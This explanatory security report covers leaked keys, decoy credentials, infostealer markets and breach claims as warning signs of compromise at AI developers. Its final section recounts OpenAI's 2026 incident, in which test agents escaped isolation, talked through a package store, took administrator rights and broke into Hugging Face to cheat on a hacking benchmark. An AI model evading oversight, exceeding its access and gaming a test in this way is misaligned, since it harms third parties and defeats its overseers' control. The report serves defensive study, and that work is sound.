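Part of the growth comes from AI-written code. GitGuardian looked at public commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In August 2025 these contained 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for people working alone. By December the rate had fallen to 13, about the same as for people working alone. The Claude Code commits were also larger for most of the year, so each had more places where a mistake could occur.

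Public code is also the smaller part of the problem. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored and in 32.2% of its customers' internal ones. Of the incidents at its customers, 28% originated entirely outside code, in chat messages, support tickets and shared documents. A developer with no exposed secrets in its public code may still have hundreds of keys stored internally, and an intruder who gets in with one credential can use them to reach more systems.

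### How long keys keep working after a warning

Two cases at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show what can happen after someone reports an exposed key. In the first, a member of xAI's technical staff published a company key on GitHub. GitGuardian's automatic system alerted the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, when GitGuardian wrote to xAI's security team. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, xAI told GitGuardian to submit the report through its reward programme for people who find flaws. The repository containing the key disappeared a few hours later. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot Grok and models apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

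The second key appeared on 13 July 2025 in a script by an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency who had earlier worked for Musk's companies. It gave access to at least 52 models, the newest of which was four days old. A security consultant emailed the employee, who soon took the repository down, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity (2025) published the story on 14 July.

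Neither article gives the date xAI cancelled the key, so 59 days is a minimum for the first case. The second case shows only that the key still worked some hours after the warning. Neither article reports any misuse. In both cases, the first warning went to the person who had made the mistake, and the page was taken down before the key was cancelled.

That order is common. Demir and colleagues notified about 1,700 websites and checked the results every day. Within two weeks, the number of keys still visible on the sites had fallen by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. Taking a key off a page does little good, because archives, search engines and perhaps a thief may already have copies, and these work until the key is cancelled.

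Cancelling a key is harder, because every program that uses it stops working until someone gives that program a new one. This may be why so many owners put it off. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested keys it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

### What a found key shows

A working key in public code shows that someone was careless and that an intruder could get in, but it is poor evidence that one has. Such carelessness is common, even among people who should know the risks. In May 2026, for example, KrebsOnSecurity reported that a contractor for the US government's cybersecurity agency had published keys to several of the agency's most privileged cloud accounts.

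Learning that a company on the Wiz list has leaked a key is barely an indicator of compromise, because 65% of the companies on the list had a verified leak. By Bayes' rule, finding a verified leak O multiplies the probability of a compromise C by P(O | C) / P(O). Since P(O) is 0.65 and P(O | C) cannot exceed 1, the factor is at most 1/0.65, or about 1.5. Someone who thought that 10% of these companies had an intruder would raise the estimate for a company with a leaked key to about 15% at most, and only if every compromised company had leaked one.

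A particular exposed key can be a much stronger warning sign, depending on what it gives access to and whether the logs contain requests that no employee made. A company without logs to check would be prudent to assume a compromise, since thieves can test a key very soon after getting it, as they did in the two cases that Wiz traced in 2026.

Many finds turn out to be less serious than they look:

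- Test keys and dummies. A cryptographic key in a software test may be genuine and protect nothing. From a manual review of 240 strings, Meli and colleagues estimated that about 94% of the leaked API keys in their collection were sensitive, but only 76% of the cryptographic keys.
- Revoked keys. When a candidate with a distinctive format, such as an OpenAI key, failed the live test, the usual reason was that its owner had already cancelled it. The door is now closed, but it was open for a time, so the old logs are still worth reading.
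- Keys of harmless scope. Some keys can only read public data, or only add records to a single stream. GitGuardian puts the share of working keys with little impact at about 10%.

Owners can't be relied on to know whether a key is safe to publish. Several of those who told Demir and colleagues that their keys were safe had granted wider permissions than they knew. One developer, whose software runs radio transmitters for drones and toys worldwide, first said that his team's key could only read public code, but it had full access. The company should check the permissions itself before it dismisses the alert.

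A clean scan is also weak evidence of safety, because scanners miss some keys and some people hide keys on purpose. One developer told Demir and colleagues that he had scrambled the keys on his site to stop scanners from flagging them, and asked which of his two methods the researchers had detected.

Scanning is still one of the cheapest ways for a frontier developer to get an early warning. The developer can act on an exposed key before anyone has used it, without having to predict how an intruder will behave. General tools often don't recognise the key formats of newer AI services, so the developer needs a scanner that recognises its own format. It also needs a monitored address for reports of exposed keys.

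## Experiments with decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key or password that a company plants where an intruder would look, with an alarm that goes off if anyone uses it.

### How a decoy works

Credentials are one of several kinds of decoy. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys, the security researcher Spitzner divided them into fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials. A developer can, for example, add a fictitious customer to its database. No invoice or support request will concern that customer, so anyone who looks up the record is probably browsing the database without a work reason.

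Most of the experiments below use a fake key for a cloud service. The steps here combine a guide by the security firm Rapid7 (2016) with an example from Atlassian, which makes workplace software:

1. The security team creates a user with no permissions, preferably in a separate cloud account that holds nothing, and generates a key for it.
2. It turns on the cloud provider's activity log and sets an alarm for any request that uses the key, including requests the provider refuses.
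3. It notes where the key will go and plants it. In Atlassian's example the place is an account with an outside supplier, and the label is "AWS root user keys" (AWS is Amazon's cloud service).
4. An intruder breaks into the supplier, finds the key and tries to list what it opens. Amazon refuses, and the alarm goes off.

Because the team planted this decoy key in only one place, the alarm also shows where the intruder has been. A frontier developer could use such keys to learn of a break-in at a supplier like Fireworks before the supplier announces it. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, by Bourke and Grzelak, describes software that Atlassian built to plant decoy keys in large numbers.

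The fourth step can take less than a minute. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes decoy keys in a settings file on a fake AI server. A program read the file at 18:57:32. Between 28 and 48 seconds later, a second machine on the same network used the key, and the alert went out at 18:58:20. An alarm built on Amazon's ordinary activity log would usually be slower, because the log delivers its records 5 to 15 minutes after the event.

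### Fake passwords beside the real one

Juels and Rivest proposed honeywords in 2013 to detect the theft of password files sooner. A website normally stores each password as a hash, a scrambled form that nobody can directly reverse. A thief who has the file can still guess passwords, hash the guesses and look for matches.

With honeywords, a site stores k hashes for each user, one for the real password and k − 1 for fakes. A separate server, the honeychecker, stores only the position of the real one. *A novel Two-Factor HoneyToken Authentication Mechanism* (2020) describes how the site checks a login. If the typed password matches none of the k hashes, the site rejects it as an ordinary error. If it matches one, the site sends that hash's position to the honeychecker, which never receives the password itself. If the position is wrong, someone has typed a fake password, probably from a stolen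 password file.

If the fakes are as plausible as the real password, a thief who has worked out all k passwords for an account picks the real one with probability 1/k. With k = 20, the first login attempt sets off the alarm 95% of the time. A thief who tries two accounts has a 1 in 400 chance of escaping notice.

In practice the fakes are often less plausible than that. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) considers a thief who knows the same users' passwords at other sites, which is realistic when billions of stolen credentials are in circulation. If a user has reused a password, that thief can pick it out of the 20. Fakes that closely resemble the real password are harder to tell from it, but a user's typing error may then match one and cause a false alarm.

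*Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) reports that no major authentication platform has adopted honeywords, decoy passwords stored alongside real ones, in more than a decade. Honeywords would also do little to detect the theft of a frontier developer's API keys and session tokens, which aren't in the password file. For staff logins, Anthropic requires more than a password, including a physical security key.

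### What happens to keys leaked on purpose

Researchers have leaked keys deliberately so often that ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) calls it a genre of its own, with examples going back to 2020. Besides CyberDesserts, four sources give useful timings:

- Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) comes from a start-up that is building a monitor for code repositories.
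- Cabra, in *LLMjacking in the Wild*, reports an experiment by Entro, which sells protection for keys.
- ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* relays timings from Cybenari. prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?* appears to describe the same experiment, with one key in each place.
- hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes thefts from a small fleet of fake servers.

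All five experiments used AWS keys.

| Source | Place | Keys | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codatus | GitHub repositories that turned public | 75 | 6 minutes after publication |
| Cabra | GitHub, Pastebin (a site for sharing text), Reddit | Not given | 9 minutes after publication at the fastest, 17 on average |
| ThreatDown | npm and PyPI (registries of software packages) | 1 each | Under 60 seconds; 119 seconds |
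| ThreatDown | GitHub; Pastebin | 1 each | 127 seconds; 50 minutes |
| ThreatDown | Web server; Docker Hub (a registry of packaged programs) | 1 each | 47 hours; 6.9 days |
| CyberDesserts | Fake AI server | Not given | 30 to 105 seconds after theft in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh |
| hrbrmstr | Fake servers | 52 sets taken | 10 seconds after theft, on two occasions |

The last two rows measure time from when a thief read the key, and the others from when it became public. Thieves test a key almost as soon as they have it. The time they take to find it varies, and can be a minute in a package registry or a week on Docker Hub.

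Codatus counted 139 uses of the keys by outsiders. Of these, 126 came from one operation that only checked repeatedly whether the keys still worked. A public scanning tool accounted for eight, and the other five came from one machine that listed the account's servers and databases. Of the 139 uses, 38 came after the repository was private again. GitHub's scanner reported the keys to Amazon, but Amazon took between 4.5 and 9 hours to restrict them, and a real thief could have finished by then.

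In two of the experiments, thieves looked for AI models to run. Entro's keys had limited access to Amazon's AI service. Some thieves looked up the account's spending or listed the available models, then made hundreds of attempts to run models, but the permissions blocked every attempt. Entro never saw the identity check that made up nearly all the traffic at Codatus, so an alarm that reacts only to that check would have missed these thieves.

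The other experiment is also the newest. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of decoy keys from one of hrbrmstr's servers. Ten seconds later it began sending 19 requests to the cheapest text model in Amazon's Nova family. Amazon refused them all. The same program also searched for the files where programmers' tools store keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the five experiments planted such a key, so they don't show how quickly thieves would use one. A frontier developer could find out more easily than anyone else, since it issues its own keys and can log every request that uses one.

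The address in an alert may not lead to the original thief. In several CyberDesserts cases, the machine that used the key had never visited the fake server, so someone else must have stolen the key and passed it on. One key was still in use 17 hours after the server went offline.

These experiments measured what automated programs do with keys left in public places. A decoy key on a public site will eventually trigger an alarm whether or not anyone is targeting the company, so the alarm is very weak evidence of compromise. An alarm from the same key in a private repository is much stronger evidence, because it means that someone has got into the repository or that the code has become public.

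### Trials against people and AI agents

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, is probably the largest study of professional attackers. More than 130 red teamers, people whom companies pay to attack their systems as a test, tried to break into a test network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they mentioned deception to the participants. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) summarizes a series of experiments in which decoys slowed experienced red teamers, confused them and set off alarms. This is good evidence about skilled people working under time pressure, but an intelligence service can take months and interact with much less of the network.

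*Towards Identifying Human Actions, Intent, and Severity of APT Attacks* (2020) followed a single tester minute by minute. The tester found a planted link after 43 minutes, began trying variations on a planted login after 66, and tried another after 94. One person's behaviour proves little, but it suggests that an alarm should also go off when someone tries a login that nearly matches a planted one.

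AI agents now carry out attacks too, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces decoys designed for them back to late 2024. Some of these decoys contain text meant to mislead the agent. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) instead tested ordinary fake assets on a mock service whose debugging page leaked a real key. In two exploratory sessions, the agent ignored decoys placed elsewhere on the service, read the real key and exported the protected records in six requests.

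Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model, 20 in each of three conditions:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the decoy exposed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | No decoy |
| Closed | 0 of 20 | No decoy |
| Offers a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented the thefts, and the decoy added no measurable protection beyond that. It did identify the attacker, whom the system then blocked for 15 minutes. In the one session without an alarm, the agent read the decoy but sent a credential the service didn't recognise.

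The 60 sessions used a model with 4 billion parameters and a single fake service, and the instructions told the agent where to look, so the result may not hold for frontier models. With 20 sessions per condition, observing no successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. But a separate trial also found that decoys are weak when a real vulnerability remains. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Agent-Trap, which places decoys beside a vulnerable page, reduced attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

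### Which alarms are false

A decoy avoids most of the base-rate problem because normal work almost never involves one. A fake key is less likely than a fake document to cause a false alarm, because someone can open a document by accident but has to copy a key and send it to the service to set it off.

Some harmless events still set off decoys:

- Curious staff. An employee who comes across "AWS root user keys" may try them, perhaps to find out how serious the leak is before reporting it.
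- Backup jobs and search tools. These open every file and read every database row, including the fake ones. They don't normally set off fake keys, because they copy a key without using it.
- Automatic scanners. A company's own secret scanner may test a decoy to see whether it works, and security firms do the same on public sites. An author at the SANS Internet Storm Center planted AWS keys on GitHub and received so many alerts, almost all caused by one company, that he or she turned them off.
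- AI agents doing legitimate work. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent that had the correct key in its instructions fetched the decoy, preferred it and lost its access.

The last of these is likely to become more common at frontier developers, whose own agents work inside their systems all day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's test agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A decoy among those secrets might have set off an alarm, and it would have been a real one, since the agents had no permission to be there.

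Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding in ways that are narrow and easy to reverse. A company that shuts down a whole training cluster after every alarm will soon be reluctant to plant decoys. In a cloud test, the system blocked a client about 0.3 seconds after it began logging in to a decoy service, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

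### What silence means

If no decoy has been set off, the probability of an intruder can be updated in the same way as for the lack of confirmed weight thefts. Here, q is the probability that an intruder, if there is one, would have set off a decoy by now. An initial probability of 20% falls to about 1% if q is 95%, but only to about 18% if q is 10%.

The experiments suggest that q varies widely. In Ghifiardi's sessions it was 19 in 20 when the decoy replaced the leak the agent was looking for, but the agent in the two earlier sessions touched no decoys. Even on GitHub, where thieves search constantly, outsiders left unused at least 18 of the 60 keys that Codatus kept public for longer than a minute. Reading a key isn't enough to trigger an alert. GitGuardian found nine of Codatus's repositories and emailed warnings, apparently without using the keys.

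For the thefts that matter most to a frontier developer, q is probably low. An employee with permission to read the weights, or an intruder who has stolen that employee's login, doesn't need to try an unfamiliar key. The alarm may also have stopped working, so the security team should occasionally use its own decoys and check that someone responds.

### Marked documents and decoy weights

A fake key can reveal that someone has been in a folder, but not whether research papers have left the company. To detect that, the company can put a web address in a document so that opening the file sends the company a request, which shows roughly when and where someone opened it. The company can also give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that it can trace a leaked passage to the copy it came from. Varying the copies works for real documents as well as fake ones, but only after a leak. *Honey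 Sheets* (2016), a study of decoy spreadsheets that researchers leaked from Google's cloud, cites earlier work that used decoy documents against insiders and intruders.

Marked documents cover only part of what a developer wants to protect. RAND points out in a later report that research insights are also spread across code, conversations and employees' heads. For example, an engineer could explain a training method to a competitor over dinner without triggering an alert.

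A decoy model file would be a large file of meaningless numbers with the name of an unreleased model, stored where no training or testing job needs it. Any attempt to read it would raise an alarm, and a thief who chose it would spend hours copying something useless. But storage systems routinely move and check large files, so the company would have to exclude that routine activity from the alarm. None of the experiments above tested such a file.

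Anthropic's May 2025 report on its security standard says that the company uses "deception technology such as honeypots" to identify threats. The safety policy behind that standard calls for traps for potential attackers. Neither document mentions marked papers or decoy weights. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections, but its summary of them mentions only "noteworthy security controls". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems.

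The lack of detail is only weak evidence that these companies don't mark documents or plant fake weights, because a decoy works better if intruders don't know about it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* similarly explains that it contains redactions because the company doesn't want to tell attackers too much about its current protections.

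## Stolen logins and breach claims on criminal markets

An intruder who can't find an exposed key can buy a stolen login. Many stolen logins come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and session tokens from infected computers. A company that monitors the criminal markets for these logins can sometimes cancel one before an intruder uses it. But sellers also offer old and invented data, so the company needs a way to check their claims.

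### From an infected computer to a sale

The infection usually starts with a download. Troy Hunt's *Experimenting with Stealer Logs in Have I Been Pwned* mentions game cheats and pirated software. (Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, which tells people whether their details have leaked.) KELA's *No, OpenAI Wasn't Breached* (2025) reports that the malware's makers rent it to other criminals, who often use teams to spread it, and that it takes data from browsers, password managers and the clipboard.

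The data stolen from one computer is called a log. *Tracking What Works* (2026) examined 53,896 logs from the summer of 2025. They contained browsing histories, lists of files and machine details, which the researchers could often use to work out what the victim had downloaded.

Criminals sell logs singly, in bulk or by subscription, and give some away to attract subscribers. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) found a median price of $5 per victim on Genesis Market, then a large shop for stolen logins. Access brokers charge more for a working way into a particular company. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, the *2026 DBIR*, puts the typical price at about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. The buyers include ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a company's data and demand payment.

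Criminals have traded stolen ChatGPT accounts since the service became popular in late 2022, a CrowdStrike executive told Axios (*AI accounts become the new attack surface*, 2026). In August 2026, thieves used infostealers to take over customers' Claude sessions and consume their paid usage. Anthropic revoked access, removed payment cards and refunded customers, according to the OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026).

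### How monitoring firms match logs to a company

Monitoring firms collect logs from forums, shops and channels on Telegram, a messaging service. In early 2025, Hunt processed 744 files containing 23 billion rows from one such channel. A typical row contains a web address, an email address and the password that someone entered there.

A company can search these rows for its email domain, which finds its staff, or for its website, which finds everyone who logged in there, most of whom are customers. Hunt's service allows either search only after the company proves that it controls the domain.

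When Hunt searched for one Fortune 500 company, he found 2,850 of its email addresses, many of them listed alongside shopping and gaming sites. The rows didn't show whether the malware had infected an office computer or an employee's own. Some rows may also be fabricated, so Hunt checks whether an account exists by entering the email address in the website's password-reset form. He never tries the password because he regards that as unauthorised access.

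Much of the data is also old or duplicated. Hunt's database already contained 69% of the 284 million email addresses in the Telegram files. Another collection shrank from billions of entries to 183 million unique credentials once Hunt removed the duplicates, according to heise online's *Have I Been Pwned*.

Even so, the logs can explain real attacks. Several organisations told Hunt that intruders were taking over customers' accounts and getting the password right the first time. The affected customers were in the logs he had just loaded.

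### Why a session token can matter more than a password

A thief with only a password may fail at the second step of a login, such as a code sent to a phone. A service issues a session token only after that step, so a thief who loads a stolen token into a browser skips the whole login.

Okta, which sells login systems, examined logs that a seller gave away on 2 August 2026. The logs came from 5,871 infected machines and contained 561 Anthropic tokens from 404 of them. 164 of the tokens had not expired, though an unexpired token may no longer work because the provider can cancel it early. Okta also found 24 working API keys for OpenAI, Google's Gemini and two other AI services.

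Okta concluded that most of the machines held tokens for AI services, but this is true only if every Google login counts as a login to an AI service. Google uses one login for all its services, and 4,144 of the machines had a Google token. About 7% of the machines had Anthropic tokens.

A company that finds an employee's data in a log therefore has to end that person's sessions as well as change the password. SANS, a security training organisation, advises replacing every credential used on the infected machine, including work credentials used on a home computer. A newer defence ties each session token to one device so that a copy is useless elsewhere, but websites have to add support for it and few have.

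### The claim of 20 million OpenAI accounts

On 6 February 2025, a user called "emirking" claimed on BreachForums, a criminal forum, to have more than 20 million access codes for OpenAI accounts. The seller had joined four weeks earlier and posted only once before, to offer infostealer logs.

The next day, Malwarebytes' *20 million OpenAI accounts offered for sale* (2025) suggested that, if the claim was true, the seller might have exploited a flaw in OpenAI's login system or obtained an administrator's credentials. Malwarebytes thought it unlikely that the seller had collected so many logins by tricking users, but it could not check the claim because the forum was offline.

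KELA compared the seller's published sample of 30 credentials for OpenAI's login page with its own collection of more than a billion stolen records. All 30 were already in the collection. They came from 14 sources that share or sell infostealer data, and the infections dated from October 2023 to July 2024. KELA concluded that most of the credentials on offer were unrelated to a breach of OpenAI's systems.

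The University of Oxford's *Guidance on recently reported alleged OpenAI data breach* quotes a more cautious statement from OpenAI. The company said it was aware of the claim and had so far found no sign that a break-in at OpenAI was behind it.

KELA's evidence that the 30 credentials themselves did not come from a breach of OpenAI is very strong. If the seller had broken into OpenAI and picked 30 users at random, and a tenth of all OpenAI users were in KELA's collection, the chance that all 30 would match would be 1 in 10³⁰. The sample also included readable passwords such as "Chatgpt999", whereas a website's own database normally holds only hashes.

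The other 20 million accounts are less certain. Even if the sample was random, 30 matches out of 30 are compatible with up to about 10% of the accounts, or 2 million, coming from somewhere else. KELA had collected only about 3 million OpenAI accounts in all of 2024, so the seller may have had many duplicates or made up the total. KELA also sells monitoring for stolen logins, and its post recommends the product. But a seller who had broken into OpenAI would have had good reason to show stronger evidence than old logs.

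### Customers, employees and administrators

Malwarebytes and KELA disagreed about whose credentials had leaked. A stolen customer login gives a thief access to that customer's chats and paid usage, but it is very weak evidence that the developer was compromised, since any company with hundreds of millions of users will have many with infected computers.

An employee's login is a much better warning, though its value depends on what it gives access to. An administrator's login is the most urgent because it may let a thief read other people's accounts, create new ones or turn off the logs. The table shows how the same kind of row can mean different things to an imaginary developer that owns example.com.

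| Email address | Website in the row | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | The developer's chatbot | A customer has an infected computer |
| Staff, at example.com | A film-streaming service | An employee's computer may be infected; any work logins on it are at risk |
| Staff, at example.com | The developer's internal login page | A thief has an employee's work login |
| Any | The administration page of the developer's cloud account | A thief may be able to control the developer's systems |

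An employee may also use a personal address for work, so the developer should search for its internal websites as well as its email domain.

Published counts often mix these groups. An index by Cybernews, a security news site, counted 1,140 incidents against OpenAI, but ComplexDiscovery's *AI at Risk* explains that most were users' logins stolen from their own devices. IBM's February 2026 figure of about 300,000 stolen ChatGPT credentials (IT Brew, 2026) also refers to chatbot accounts. That is a tenth of KELA's figure for 2024, which suggests that these totals depend heavily on what each firm collects and how it removes duplicates.

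Figures for employees are scarcer:

- In the Cybernews index, 35% of employees at Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and 33% at the research group EleutherAI used passwords that had appeared in earlier breaches, according to Business News Wales. The malware need not have infected any of them.
- A related study of 52 AI tools found that 51% of them had lost corporate credentials. Those for productivity, such as note-taking, averaged 1,332 per company, as Security Today's *Analysis of AI Tools Shows 85 Percent Have Been Breached* (2025) reports.
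- KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found two employees of Paradox.ai, which makes hiring software, in infostealer data. One had lost GitHub credentials.

None of these gives the number of stolen employee logins at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Each developer can easily look up its own number, but outsiders can't do so through Hunt's service because they don't control the developer's domain. SOCRadar, another monitoring firm, reports that a worm (a self-spreading program) designed to steal credentials took data from two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026.

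### How to test a breach claim

Sellers have several reasons to lie. According to Connor and Gates's *Make the dark web your early warning system*, which draws on their work at IBM, some criminals claim to have a famous company's data, then tell interested buyers it has already gone and offer them something else. Others have the data but hide the victim's name, advertising only the company's size and industry. A search for the company's name produces false alarms from the first group and misses the second.

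A company can test a claim in four steps:

1. **Examine the sample.** Rows with web addresses and readable passwords point to infostealer logs. Source code or internal documents need another explanation, such as a theft from the company, a supplier or an employee. If the seller offers no sample, the claim is only an advertisement.
2. **Find its age.** The newest record matters most. If a supposedly fresh theft contains nothing from the past year, it is probably old data.
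3. **Compare it with earlier leaks.** A complete match, as in the OpenAI case, suggests that the seller has repackaged them. The lack of a match is weaker evidence of a new theft, because no firm has collected every leak.
4. **Look for details that only an insider would know**, such as the name of an unreleased model or the identifier of a commit in a private repository. The company can check these against its own records. A decoy record or a marked document in the sample would also show where it came from.

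A seller can pass the fourth step with a few real files and still lie about the rest, so a genuine sample proves only that the seller has those files. The seller's record is also worth checking, though Verizon notes that ransomware gangs reuse old breaches and invent new ones to build a reputation.

### The Mistral claim of May 2026

In May 2026 the group TeamPCP advertised about 450 internal Mistral repositories for roughly $25,000 and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes them as about 5 gigabytes of code for training, testing and delivering models. That averages about 11 megabytes per repository, which is plausible for code but far too small for the weights of a large model.

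Outsiders could verify little in the offer. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* lists the subjects the seller said the files covered, such as fine-tuning and "future projects", but anyone could guess that an AI company would have files on these. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no public evidence that the files were authentic, and neither did a later account by the security firm PolySwarm.

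The timing made the claim more plausible. On 11 and 12 May, the same worm that reached the two OpenAI devices had put malicious versions of Mistral's software into public package registries. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that the incident involved one developer's device but had no impact on the company's infrastructure. A developer's device often holds credentials for private repositories, so this statement and the seller's claim could both be true. According to TechRadar, Mistral also confirmed that someone had compromised a code management system, but said that its core code was unaffected.

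TeamPCP's next large claim was at least partly true. Sophos reports that about a week later, GitHub confirmed the group had copied roughly 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories through an employee's device. That confirmation and Mistral's own admission about its code-management system make it likely that some Mistral code was stolen, but the figure of 450 repositories comes only from the seller.

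Some retellings left out that uncertainty. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, records the theft as fact. Anyone who uses such databases to count breaches will include some sellers' claims as confirmed.

### How often a stolen login comes first

Intruders used stolen credentials as the first step in 13% of the breaches Verizon analysed for 2026, and at some point in 39%. Verizon also looked for ransomware victims in earlier infostealer logs and other credential leaks. It found no leak within the year for 27% of them. Half of the rest had a leak in the 95 days before the gang published their names.

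Half of 73% is about 37% of all victims, but Bradley (2026), in *What Security Leaders Need to Know About the 2026 DBIR*, gives the figure as half of all victims. He works for Flare, which sells monitoring of criminal markets.

Leaks are so common that even 37% doesn't show that a leak predicts an attack. The median small organisation in Verizon's data had seven in a year, and the median larger one had about 20. If seven leaks fall at random over a year, the chance that at least one falls in a given 95 days is 88%. With only two leaks, it is still 45%. Verizon published no comparison with similar organisations that weren't hit by ransomware, so its figures can't show how much a leak raises the odds of an attack. The 95 days also overstate the warning time, since a gang breaks in some time before it names the victim.

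A sale might be a stronger signal than a leak, because someone has paid for the login. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023), a study of purchases on one criminal market, suggests reporting such sales to the organisations concerned. But researchers can rarely observe purchases without infiltrating a market.

In February 2026, an infostealer infected the computer of an employee at Context.ai, a maker of AI office tools. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* found that the stolen data included company logins for Google and several developer tools. In March, according to Trend Micro's timeline, an intruder used a token stolen from Context.ai to enter the Google account of an employee at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Vercel announced the breach on 19 April.

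Hudson Rock had obtained the log more than a month before the announcement. The firm, which sells warnings based on such logs, argues that prompt action would have prevented the whole attack. That is possible, but the intruder was already using the token in March, so the warning may have come too late. The link between the log and the break-in is also Hudson Rock's inference, made partly because it knew of no other infection at Context.ai.

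Vercel could easily have missed the log even if it had been watching for its own staff's stolen logins, because the infected computer belonged to someone at another company. Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai, but one of its employees had signed up for the office tool with a work account and granted it full permissions, as Context.ai explained in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). A frontier developer would need to know which outside tools its employees have connected to their work accounts, and get warnings about the companies that make them.

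## Alerts inside one laboratory from May to July 2026

The fullest public record of warnings at a frontier developer concerns an intrusion by the developer's own models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research model that it did not intend to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, models try to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Working as agents, the models got past the isolation and broke into OpenAI's research systems, and then into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat on the test.

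OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives times for the main events. The table uses these times to show how many calendar days of warning each sign gave before 11 July, when the agents first extracted internal data from one of Hugging Face's production machines.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approx.) | An agent using an improvised message board; internet access that the rules did not allow | No response reported | 46 days |
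| 27 June | A port sweep inside the research environment | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the test run on | 14 days |
| 5 July | Administrator-level compromise, found after an outage | Rebuilt the affected system; resumed tests on 7 July | 6 days |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests | Stopped the tests | None (8 days late) |

The table leaves out traces that nobody is known to have noticed at the time, because a record found only afterwards was not a warning. It therefore omits the first item on OpenAI's own list, a file that an agent wrote on 20 April, 82 days before the breach, and that investigators found in August.

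### 26 May: internet access against the rules

The agents left their notes in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran so that agents could install what they needed without going online. In the earliest message, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. OpenAI reports that around that time an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using Artifactory as a message board.

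Both had possible ordinary explanations. Some research jobs were allowed to use the internet through a controlled service, and the settings varied by job, so an unexpected connection could have been a configuration mistake. The agents also had a valid shared login for Artifactory, so they could leave notes there without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI does not say which explanation the team accepted or whom the team told.

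The team would have needed to know what the agents were doing at the other end of those connections to interpret the signs correctly. That evening, agents used Hugging Face users' access tokens, found in public, to write files and create a repository on the site. The warning came too late to protect these users. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

Press accounts differ on what OpenAI knew in May. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew its models were using a software flaw to get online. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says the agents hacked for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. The technical report supports an account between these two, in which some employees saw the activity but may not have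 known how the agents were getting out.

### 27 June: a port sweep during a hacking test

On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a series of attempts to connect to many machines to see which services respond. Intruders do this to map a network. The responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the run was also using Artifactory as a message board and as a "network pivot", a stepping stone to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

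The on-call staff had an unusually good innocent explanation for the port sweep, because ExploitGym tells models to attack software. A port sweep is fairly likely during such a test whether or not the agents have escaped, so on its own it is weak evidence of an escape. The pivot was a much stronger indicator than the alert that led to it, because agents that stay within the test's limits have no reason to use a shared package store as a route to other machines. The staff may have applied the explanation for the port sweep to the pivot as well, though OpenAI doesn't give their reasons.

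The responders also appear to have missed that, on the evening of 26 June, agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. OpenAI first mentions finding an unauthorised account on 5 July. If someone had compared the list of administrators with the list of authorised people after the alert of 27 June, OpenAI could have found one eight days sooner.

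### 5 July: a compromise and a quick repair

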